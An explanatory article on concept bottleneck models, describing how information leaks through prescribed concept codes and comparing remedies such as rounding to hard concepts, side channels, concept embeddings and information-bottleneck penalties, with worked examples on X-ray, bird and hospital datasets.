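# Training neural networks to follow a prescribed internal code without carrying other information

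## What a prescribed code is, and how other information gets into it

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a chosen internal layer is the network's representation of the input. Ordinarily, training determines what those numbers mean, and nobody can say beforehand what the seventh will stand for. With a prescribed code, the designer chooses the meanings in advance. For example, the seventh number must be 1 if a knee X-ray shows a bone spur and 0 if it does not, and training pushes the layer towards those values. The labelled properties that the code must express, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space, are its concepts. Any other property of the input is a nuisance, even one that would help with the answer. The encoder is the part of the network that produces the representation, and the task head is the part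 that turns it into the answer.

A layer can follow its prescribed code and still carry other information. For example, a value that should be 1 may be 0.99 for one kind of patient and 0.90 for another, and the task head can use the difference. This extra information is usually called leakage. Researchers disagree about how to remove it, when it can be considered gone, and whether removing it must reduce accuracy.

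The alternative to prescribing a code is to let the network train freely and then look for the concepts with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's representation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on photographs of birds. Linear probes on an ordinary network got attributes such as wing colour wrong about 9% of the time, while networks with the attributes built in as a code got them wrong about 3% of the time. A probe also gives no clear way to change one concept inside the network without changing the others, which is most of what people want a code for.

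### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues took up an older idea, predicting concepts first and the answer from the concepts, and made it a recipe for almost any network. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards its label. The result is a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. With x for the input, c for the true concepts, y for the true answer, g for the encoder and f for the task head, the network's answer is f(g(x)), and the loss is

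L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task measures how far f(g(x)) is from y, and L_concept measures how far g(x) is from c. The designer chooses the positive number λ. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, the encoder is eventually trained only to match the concept labels.

There are three ways to train such a model, and the choice strongly affects leakage. Joint training minimises the whole sum at once, so errors in the final answer also change the encoder. Sequential training fits the encoder to the concept labels, freezes it, and then trains the head on the encoder's outputs. Independent training fits the encoder in the same way but trains the head on the true concept labels c, and connects the two only afterwards. An independently trained head therefore receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models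 with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason for its weaker performance.

Koh and colleagues tried all three training methods on two datasets that most later work has reused. One holds 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3 as the answer. The other, CUB, holds 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes and 200 species. On the X-rays, using the code did not increase the error. The root mean square error was 0.418 with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the jointly trained CBM 19.9%, and the sequentially and independently trained CBMs about 24%. Koh and colleagues attributed the joint model's advantage over the other two CBMs to its freedom to modify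 the concepts to improve its answers, which is close to a description of leakage.

The selling point was intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with the true one and the head recomputes the answer. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so that training heavily favoured the answer over the concepts, inserting the true concepts made the error slightly worse.

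### All of the concept, and only the concept

To say what went wrong there one needs a measure of what a unit carries. The entropy of a variable N is the uncertainty about it, in bits: H(N) = −Σ p(n) log₂ p(n). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty once another variable is known, I(Z;N) = H(N) − H(N|Z). Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a third variable:

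I(Z;N|C) = H(N|C) − H(N|C,Z)

The measure of leakage has to be conditional on the concepts. If a nuisance agrees with a concept nine times in ten, a flawless yes-or-no code for the concept carries about 0.53 bits about the nuisance. This is not a fault in the code, because the true label carries exactly as much. Leakage is the information the code carries about the nuisance beyond what the concepts provide, I(Z;N|C), which is zero for a flawless code.

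A designer may want a unit Z to be both sufficient and minimal for its concept C. Z is sufficient if it carries all the information that the input X contains about C, so that I(Z;C) = I(X;C). Z is minimal if it adds no information about X once C is known, so that I(Z;X|C) = 0. Sufficiency alone doesn't exclude any information, since, as *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) points out, the raw input is trivially sufficient. Achille and Soatto's *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) shows that a sufficient representation is maximally insensitive to nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

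The CBM loss rewards sufficiency but not minimality. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes this its central criticism. L_concept penalises a unit from which the concept is hard to predict, but in the worst case a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy it. Even when the unit's output is itself the predicted probability of the concept, it can carry other information. The loss pulls that output towards exactly 0 or 1, which would leave no room for anything else, but the pull weakens as the output gets close, and training stops before it gets there. Many inputs are also ambiguous. For a blurred X-ray, the output that minimises the concept loss is a probability such as 0.7, which varies with the blur, so even a perfectly trained encoder outputs more than the label.

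### A worked example

Suppose the concept c and a nuisance variable n are independent, and each equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is y = c AND n, which is 1 only when both are 1. One unit encodes c, and the head outputs 1 when that unit's value is above 0.95.

| c | n | Correct answer | Unit's output | Rounded | Head's answer | Head's answer once the unit is set to the true c |
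|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's output, rounded to the nearest whole number, always matches the concept c. Knowing c alone leaves the nuisance n completely uncertain, so H(N|C) = 1 bit, but c and the exact output together determine n, so H(N|C,Z) = 0. The output therefore carries 1 bit of information about the nuisance beyond what c provides, or I(Z;N|C) = 1 bit. The head uses that bit to be right 100% of the time. A predictor that receives only c can be right at most 75% of the time, because both answers are equally likely when c is 1.

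Now suppose an overseer sets the unit to the true value of the concept. When c is 1, the unit becomes exactly 1, the head answers 1 whatever n is, and accuracy falls back to 75%. The unit already rounded to the correct value, so the intervention only removed the decimals.

Joint training would find this arrangement because it can lower the total loss. Under cross-entropy with natural logarithms, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the unit's average loss is about 0.058 because its outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. A head restricted to c cannot get its own loss below 0.347, while a head with access to the leaked bit can bring it close to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total for any λ up to about 6. Raising λ further is not enough to prevent the leak, because the encoder can shrink the gap between its outputs. With outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 in place of 0.99 and 0.90 (and 0.001 and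 0.01 at the lower end), the leak lowers the total for any λ up to about 63. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example with animals. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but an encoder can put "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, which lowers concept accuracy slightly but makes the answer much more accurate.

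The example also shows how a check can miss the leak. A probe that receives only the unit's output and applies one threshold to it recovers n in at most three cases out of four, because n is 1 at both ends of the scale, whereas a probe with two thresholds recovers it every time.

### The first demonstrations

Two short papers showed in 2021 that trained models do carry other information in a prescribed code. In the earlier one, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) jointly trained models on the knee X-rays with a single concept unit, once for each of the ten concepts. Each unit was meant to represent only one clinical sign. They compared these models with predictors that received only the true value of the same concept. The predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close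 to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues thought that sequential training lets little other information into the code, since an encoder that is not trained on the answer has no incentive to encode it. They reported that the sequential model's errors were similar to those of the true concept. Their own results fit this account slightly less well, because the sequential model did better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equalled it for the tenth, with standard deviations below 0.01. They also drew saliency maps, which show the pixels a unit responds to most, and found that the "wing pattern" units responded to the entire bird under both joint and independent training. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledged, existing saliency methods may not suit the purpose.

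Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training on the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but neither the training data nor the test data contained any fours or fives. The true concept labels were therefore always zero and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers trained the encoder on those labels alone, froze it, and trained a head on its outputs. The head reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

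Nothing in the encoder's training rewarded it for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues explain the leakage geometrically. A soft concept value, one passed on as a real number, depends on how far the input lies from the encoder's boundary for that concept, so it records the input's position along that direction. In their digit experiment, the "four" unit tracked the main axis of variation in the images (a correlation of −0.72), and a predictor that received only the position along that axis could tell odd from even 86% of the time. Joint training rewards leakage, but a real-valued output will usually carry some of the geometry of the data even without that reward.

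They showed the same thing with meaningless concepts, defined by slicing the space of images with random planes. A head that received soft predictions of 100 such concepts told odd from even 92.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for one that received the yes-or-no labels. Only the difference between the two figures counts as leakage under the definition above, because the 78.3% comes from the labels themselves. But that 78.3% also shows that a strictly minimal code can still reveal a lot about the input if it has enough concepts.

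Another of their experiments used joint training and resembles the AND example. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the code had units for only two of them. Given the true signs of those two, an ordinary network scored 0.875 on the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The CBM scored 0.999. Each of its two units predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit with no information about that number would have scored 0.5. Adding a free unit for the missing concept did not fix this, nor did forcing the units to be uncorrelated, since uncorrelated variables can still share a lot of information.

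Both 2021 papers tested for surplus information that helps with the answer. Almudévar and colleagues have since tested for surplus information that is irrelevant to the task, such as the orientation of the scene in synthetic images of coloured shapes. A jointly trained CBM's representation still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation beyond what the concepts removed. That was half as much as in an ordinary network, although the loss gave the CBM no incentive either to encode orientation or to discard it.

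### Who wants a clean code

Leakage most obviously matters to people who have to correct the model. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, changes that one value, and expects a better grade. If the code is leaky, she may get a worse one. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, the newest work on this failure, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) add that a model may have hundreds of concepts and an overseer will check only a few, so each partial correction needs to help in practice. They find that the harm is associated with incomplete concept sets, which leave some doubt about the answer (H(Y|C) > 0). In the AND example, H(Y|C) is half a bit.

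Most of the serious cases come from medicine. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, says a key advantage of CBMs is that clinicians can correct a concept and have the diagnosis update, but it also notes the burden of labelling every concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look) and tumour stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated, so a unit for grade can easily pick up stage, but they have separate clinical definitions, and doctors need a proper assessment of each to plan treatment. Ordinary testing would not reveal the mixture, because two models can have essentially the same concept accuracy when only one of them leaks, as Parisini and colleagues show. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*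 (2026) also reports that leakage harms the *use* of concepts far more than their detection.

Even a code that carries no other information is only as good as its labels, though. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* took the concept labels for its CBM from another model, BiomedCLIP, rather than from experts, and therefore warns against treating the CBM's concept values as validated clinical labels. Removing all other information from such a code would leave it reproducing BiomedCLIP's labels, including any errors.

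Some researchers hope that a prescribed code will make models more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), because an attribute shared by many species is not tied to a single background. They did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same benefit.

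Privacy and fairness come up less often than one might expect. A hospital might want to share a representation without revealing a patient's sex or ethnicity, and leakage would defeat that purpose. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) mentions both as legitimate concerns, but only in connection with shortcut learning, in which a model exploits accidental correlations, and regards shortcut learning as a problem of neural networks in general. A minimal code with zero leakage reveals no more than the concepts do, but if the concepts correlate with ethnicity, it will still pass on all of that information.

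### The rival remedies

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, so that the decimals cannot carry other information. Almudévar and colleagues keep the real numbers and add a loss term that penalizes the encoder for any information a unit carries beyond its concept. Adversarial training uses a second network that learns to predict the nuisance from the representation, and adjusts the encoder until those predictions fail. Other methods look for the directions in the representation along which the nuisance varies, then either delete them or train the head to ignore them. The remaining proposal is to add a side channel, a second set of units for whatever the concepts do not cover. Espinosa Zarlenga defends such extra information, arguing that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any cannot be accurate.

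## The view that the code should be discrete

In the AND example, the unit leaked information through the decimals of its output. Supporters of discrete codes remove those decimals by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. They also train the encoder and the head separately, so that no gradient from the task can shape the concept values. Researchers call the result a hard CBM, and a model that passes on real numbers a soft CBM. A hard CBM has no penalty to tune, and nobody has to list the nuisances in advance. Parisini and colleagues make the strongest claim for hard CBMs, which is that they cannot leak "by definition" because their concept learning is independent of the task and their head receives only binary values.

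### How a hard CBM produces an answer

The design comes from Havasi and colleagues, who use independent training, so the head learns only from true labels of 0 or 1. For a new input, the encoder gives a probability for each concept, which must then be converted to 0 or 1.

The simplest way is to round once. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a threshold for a concept that stands alone and picks the most probable member of a mutually exclusive group. Havasi and colleagues instead draw 200 complete sets of zeros and ones according to the probabilities, run the head on each set, and average the answers:

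p(y|x) = the average of p(y|c) over sets c drawn from p(c|x)

Averaging lets the decimals affect the answer slightly. In the AND example, a head trained on true labels learns to give y = 1 a probability of 0.5 when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. If the encoder gives c a probability of 0.99, the averaged answer is 0.495, and if it gives 0.90, the answer is 0.45. This difference reflects only the encoder's uncertainty about c. The head could not have learned from the true labels that 0.90 stands for n = 0, so the model's accuracy stays at 75%.

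Separate training seems to provide much of the protection even without rounding. When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts by hand, the soft models trained jointly or sequentially got worse. The independently trained soft model improved, as the hard models did, and like theirs, its head had learned only from true labels.

### Why hard models lose accuracy, and the autoregressive repair

A hard CBM can do worse than a soft one even when its concepts fully determine the answer. Havasi and colleagues traced this to the encoder, which predicts each concept independently given the input. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder assigns each a probability of 0.5 because the photograph is poor. Independent draws give both fur and scales a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half of the sets describe an impossible animal. With five such pairs, only one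 set in 32 is possible. The hard head's training data contained no impossible sets, whereas a soft head can learn how to interpret a pair of 0.5s.

To fix this, Havasi and colleagues use autoregressive prediction. The encoder predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier values to predict each later one. Once it has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. This complicates interventions, because correcting the tenth concept should also change the probabilities of the first nine. Havasi and colleagues therefore sample the uncorrected concepts as usual, then weight each sampled set by the probability of the corrected values given the concepts sampled before them.

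They tested this on CUB and on hospital records of 17,289 patients from the MIMIC-III database. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets were complete, so missing concepts could not explain any difference. Concept accuracy here means getting every concept right at once.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right |
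|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model scored highest on the hospital records and within a point of the best soft model on the birds. The clearest sign of leakage came from a soft joint model with λ = 0.01, which got all the bird concepts right only 0.1% of the time but the species right 82.1% of the time.

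The plain hard model's 20-point lead over the independent soft model on bird concepts is harder to attribute to discreteness. Both encoders had the same training objective and scored the same on the hospital records. But on the birds, Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft ones for 60, which may explain most of the gap.

### The first side channel

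Autoregression cannot supply information that the concepts lack, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of extra unlabeled binary units, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. The encoder learns the named concepts from their labels and the extra units from the answer. A small additional network estimates the extra units from the concepts alone, so an overseer who wants an answer based only on named concepts can switch the channel off.

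The same network provides an estimate of a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts supply. A complete set of concepts scores 1. In the AND example, the concepts supply 0.31 of the 0.81 available bits, so the score is about 0.38.

Havasi and colleagues then removed groups of concepts from training. The hard models matched the accuracy of soft joint models with the side channel on, and did as well as hard models trained without a side channel when it was off. They concluded that the channel captures precisely the information that soft models leak. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. Interventions still worked, though less well on the bird data when training had used only one or two groups of concepts.

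### Stochastic CBMs

Autoregression is slow because it predicts the concepts one after another. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that it took 15 times as long as a plain hard CBM to make predictions on CUB. Their alternative represents all the dependencies between concepts at once. The encoder outputs the mean and covariance matrix of a normal distribution over the concepts' logits, the real numbers that a sigmoid turns into probabilities. The model draws a set of logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept.

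A correction then spreads by a standard formula. If S is the set of corrected concepts and R the rest, the new mean for the rest is

μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

where η′_S holds the corrected logits and the Σs are blocks of the covariance matrix. Suppose "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" have logits with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the crown starts at a probability of 0.50. An overseer marks the primary colour as yellow. Vandenhirtz and colleagues move a corrected logit in the right direction as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which here is 2.58. The crown's mean logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 ≈ 2.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.89.

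Before any corrections, the gains were small. On CUB, the plain hard model identified the species 67.7% of the time, the autoregressive model 69.2% and the better stochastic version 69.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images with concept labels produced by another model, the autoregressive model did slightly worse than the plain hard one (68.9% against 69.7%), while the stochastic one reached 71.7%. Corrections brought a larger benefit, especially the first few, which matters when a person has time to check only a handful of concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the same distribution to a side channel, so that corrections can affect it too.

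However, Vandenhirtz and colleagues gave up half of the original protection by training the encoder and head jointly. The head receives zeros and ones, but a technique called straight-through Gumbel-Softmax replaces the sampling step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so the task can shape the encoder again. The researchers trained the heads of the autoregressive models separately, and these models caught up with or overtook the stochastic ones once nearly all the concepts were corrected. They credited the separate training for this.

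### How much a hard code can hide

Once the task shapes the encoder, rounding alone does not guarantee that the code carries no other information, because a hard code can hold far more information than it needs to. The 112 units of a CUB model can hold up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. In the usual version of CUB, the full set of 112 labels also carries at most 7.6 bits, because every photograph of a species has the same labels, decided by majority vote.

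A jointly trained model could use the spare capacity by making systematic concept errors. For example, eight units could encode the species as a binary number, since 2⁸ = 256. If those eight matched their labels half the time and the other 104 were perfect, average concept accuracy would still be 96.4%. Checking each concept separately would expose the eight, but errors spread over all the units would be harder to find. Allowing at most two errors anywhere gives 6,329 patterns, or 12.6 bits, with at least 98.2% of concepts correct. The head could decode these patterns if the correct label sets differ enough for errors to be recognizable. The hard models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues got 95% of CUB concepts right, so an average photograph already had between five and six errors, and systematic errors could go unnoticed among them.

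Rounding does increase the penalty for leaks. In the AND example, a single hard unit can leak only by outputting 0 when c is 1 and n is 0. The head is then always right, but the unit is wrong about c in a quarter of all cases. With cross-entropy losses and answers averaged over draws, this leak lowers the total loss only if λ is below 1. A designer can therefore stop the hard leak in this example by raising λ, but could not stop the soft leak that way.

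Exploratory experiments on CUB suggest that jointly trained models put the extra information mostly in low-entropy concepts, such as attributes that few birds have. The experiments used soft models and kept the original labels for each photograph, which makes the task harder. A sequentially trained model identified about 40% of species and a jointly trained one about 70%. When every concept was replaced by its label, the joint model fell to about 15%, compared with 30% for the sequential model and 50% for an independently trained one. The joint models' concept values differed most from the sequential model's on low-entropy concepts, though the strength of this relationship varied between runs. A concept that is true of 5% of photographs has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves about 0.71 bits of a one-bit unit unused.

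Separate joint training runs also encoded the extra information in similar ways if they started from the same pre-trained network. The head of one such model worked almost as well on the concept values of another. Models trained from scratch did not share their encodings. A bigger problem for the discrete view is that the sequential model's head did better with a joint model's concept values, which it had never trained on, than with its own. Changes in when concepts switched on therefore carried some of the extra information in a form that an ordinary head could already use, and rounding may not remove such changes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues reported accuracy, calibration and the effect of corrections, but no one in this line of work has yet measured how much a jointly trained hard code leaks.

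Separate training removes the incentive for such errors, but errors can still carry information by accident. If an encoder misses wing colour whenever a bird is in shade, its errors carry information about the shade. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* counts only the information about the answer that soft values add to hard ones, so a hard code has zero leakage by definition. The information about shade does count as leakage under I(Z;N|C), but a head trained on true labels has at least had no chance to learn to use that information.

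Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that even correct hard concepts leak if they are irrelevant to the task. They rely on the random-plane experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, but the information in that experiment came from the prescribed labels, so the objection is a reason to choose concepts carefully rather than evidence of leakage. The experiment also gives some support to rounding, because going from 50 random concepts to 100 raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points with soft values but by only 0.1 with hard labels.

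### Concept embeddings, the opposite choice

By contrast, *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2022) gives each concept more capacity by replacing its single number with a vector. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. An overseer intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0. Training randomly replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time, so that the head learns to respond to corrections.

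The gain in accuracy was large when much of the answer could not be inferred from the concepts. On one synthetic task, the embedding model beat CBMs with one number per concept by up to 45%. On photographs of celebrities, it also beat a network trained without concept labels by about 5%. The estimated mutual information between the input and the embeddings rose throughout training, whereas the one-number models tended to lose information about the input.

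A supporter of discrete codes would call this a leak, because both vectors depend on the input and setting p to 1 still passes on whatever else c⁺ contains. The paper reports that the model tolerates a few wrong corrections, and suggests that the "incorrect" vectors still carry useful information about the task. It also reports that a linear probe on a model trained with 28 of the CUB concepts predicted the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, and treats this as a sign of interpretability. Some of that information is legitimate, because the 28 concepts already reveal a good deal about the species, but nobody prescribed the rest. Vandenhirtz and colleagues likewise suspected leakage when an embedding model had the worst concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the best task accuracy.

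### What rounding leaves in place

Almudévar and colleagues call the hard CBM's bottleneck "ad-hoc" because the head reads binarized predictions, but nothing constrains the layer that produces them. The digit experiment with no fours or fives shows how much other information that layer can hold, since Mahinpei and colleagues trained the leaky encoder in that experiment the same way a hard CBM's encoder is trained.

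Defenders of hard codes can reply that only the zeros and ones reach the head, so only they can influence the answer. This is a good reply if the concern is whether an explanation or a correction can be trusted, and if the model rounds once instead of averaging over random draws. Rounding also protects a hospital that shares only the rounded code. It is not enough for anyone who stores the unrounded values, trains a second head on them, or needs the layer itself to carry no other information, because those cases require changing the encoder.

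## The view that surplus information should be penalised directly

Supporters of information penalties change the encoder by estimating how much information the layer carries and adding that estimate to the loss. The concept values can stay real numbers.

Two such penalties appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the information that a unit carries beyond its concept, while *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises all the information in the concept layer.

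### The information bottleneck

Both penalties come from the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. They wanted a representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

The first term measures how much information Z contains about the input X, and the second measures how much it contains about the answer Y. The positive number β sets how much input information is worth keeping for each bit about the answer.

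Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for a deep network, because that would require the distribution of Z over all possible inputs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi et al., 2017) replaces it with an easily computed upper bound. The encoder outputs a probability distribution p(z|x) for each input, and the penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of that distribution from a fixed reference distribution. KL(p || q) is the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

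A single reference distribution for all inputs works badly with a prescribed code. Suppose a unit should be at +3 when a concept is present and at −3 when it is absent, with noise of variance 1 around both values. This code carries at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. But its divergence from a standard normal distribution is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats, so the penalty would pull both values towards zero and erase the concept. Almudévar and colleagues avoid this by using a separate reference distribution for each value of a concept.

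### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar and colleagues call their design a Minimal CBM. For a yes-or-no concept such as "bone spur", the unit has a target of +3 if the spur is there and −3 if it is not. The encoder computes a number g(x), and the network adds random noise ε from a normal distribution with variance 1:

z = g(x) + ε

The noise hardly affects the concept, because the two targets are six standard deviations apart. When g(x) is exactly on target, z has the wrong sign only about once in 740 draws. But the noise masks small differences between inputs that share a concept value, and a soft code leaks information through those differences.

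The paper uses fixed targets in its main text and describes in an appendix a small network that computes targets from the concept. The bound derived below holds in both cases, but only fixed targets are a code set in advance.

### Why distance from the target bounds the leakage

The leakage I(Z;X|C) compares two distributions. One is p(z|x), the values that the unit produces for a particular X-ray. The other is p(z|c), the values it produces for all X-rays with the same concept value, mixed together. Leakage is the average divergence between them:

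I(Z;X|C) = E[KL(p(z|x) || p(z|c))]

If every X-ray with a bone spur gave the same distribution of values, the two would coincide and the leakage would be zero.

Computing p(z|c) would require running the encoder on every possible X-ray, so Almudévar and colleagues substitute a reference q(z|c), a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the target. The effect of the substitution follows from splitting a logarithm:

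log[p(z|x) / q(z|c)] = log[p(z|x) / p(z|c)] + log[p(z|c) / q(z|c)]

Averaging over inputs and noise gives

E[KL(p(z|x) || q(z|c))] = I(Z;X|C) + E[KL(p(z|c) || q(z|c))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the leakage. Training that reduces the left side therefore lowers an upper bound on the leakage.

The left side also has a very simple form. Let t be the target. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the logarithm of p(z|x)/q(z|c) is [(z − t)² − (z − g(x))²]/2. Substituting z = g(x) + ε turns this into [(g(x) − t)² + 2ε(g(x) − t)]/2. The noise averages to zero, which leaves

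KL(p(z|x) || q(z|c)) = (g(x) − t)² / 2

The information penalty reduces to half the squared difference between the encoder's output and the target. If the encoder outputs 2.2 and the target is 3, the penalty is 0.8²/2 = 0.32 nats.

Unlike the usual concept loss, the squared error penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so 3.8 costs the same 0.32 nats as 2.2.

### The loss and one training step

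The full loss has three terms:

L = L_task + β · L_concept + γ · Σ (g_j(x) − t_j)² / 2

The sum is over the units, and t_j is the target for the true value of concept j. L_task and L_concept are the same kinds of loss as in an ordinary CBM, with β in place of λ. The new weight, γ, sets the strength of the information penalty.

In the AND example, the answer is 1 only if both the concept c and the nuisance n are 1. Suppose that in one training step the input has c = 1 and n = 0, and the encoder outputs 2.2. The network adds random noise, here −0.5, and passes the result, z = 1.7, to the task head and to a predictor that estimates c from z. It then computes the three losses and adjusts its weights to reduce their sum.

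The penalty pushes g(x) up towards 3 with a strength of 0.8γ. The task loss may push it down, because the head could use an output below 3 to detect that n is 0. The value of γ determines whether, after many steps, the outputs for n = 1 and n = 0 are nearly equal or far enough apart for the head to use the difference.

The published training algorithm computes the squared error from the noisy z, whereas the formula uses g(x). In this step, that gives (1.7 − 3)² instead of (2.2 − 3)². The average gradient is the same either way, because the noise adds exactly 1 to the expected squared error whatever the encoder does.

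### How strong the penalty has to be

When the task loss is a cross-entropy in nats, γ = 1 is a natural threshold. Surplus information can reduce the task loss by at most I(Z;Y|C), the information it gives about the answer. This is at most I(Z;X|C), since Z depends on the answer only through the input, and I(Z;X|C) is at most the penalty. So when γ is at least 1, a leak increases the weighted penalty by at least as much as it reduces the task loss, if the concepts are clearly visible in the input and the rare sign errors are ignored.

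When γ is below 1, a leak can reduce the total loss. Suppose that in the AND example the encoder outputs 4 when both c and n are 1, and 2 when only c is. Each value is 1 away from the target of 3, which adds a penalty of 0.5 nats whenever c is 1, or 0.25 nats on average. The head gains about 0.49 bits of information about n when c is 1, which reduces its average loss by about 0.17 nats. With γ = 1, the penalty is larger than this reduction. With γ = 0.3, the penalty is only 0.075 nats, so training would favour the leak.

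Information that is useless for the answer is easier to remove. It does not reduce the task loss, so in principle any positive γ is enough to remove it.

### What the noise contributes

The size of a leak depends on the spread of g(x) compared with the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of g(x) among inputs with the same concept value. The variance of z among those inputs is then 1 + s², of which the noise contributes 1. A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so one unit leaks at most

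½ · log₂(1 + s²) bits

| Spread s | Most that one unit can leak | Most that 112 such units can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 56 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 18 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.007 bits | 0.8 bits |

The last column uses the number of concepts in CUB, the bird dataset. A spread that is negligible in one unit can add up across a large code.

All of these limits hold only when the noise is present. Suppose the encoder outputs 3.0 when n is 1 and 2.9 when n is 0. Someone who sees only the noisy value can guess n correctly about 52% of the time, but someone who sees g(x) itself can be right every time. Averaging repeated runs on the same input reduces the noise, so someone who could average 100 runs would guess correctly about 69% of the time.

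Almudévar and colleagues specify the noise for training but do not state whether they keep it when testing the model or probing for leakage. If the probes were given noisy values, a low score confirms what the bound predicts, but the noise-free outputs might still reveal more. If the probes were given the noise-free outputs, a low score is stronger evidence than the bound provides, because the encoder itself must have stopped separating the inputs in any way the probes could detect. A hospital that wanted to rely on the bound would have to store only noisy values and draw them once per patient.

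### What the penalty removed

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues use the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR). It takes the uncertainty about a nuisance N that remains once the concepts are known, and gives the share of it that the representation removes:

URR = I(Z;N|C) / H(N|C)

The leaky unit in the AND example has a URR of 100%, and a flawless code has a URR of 0%.

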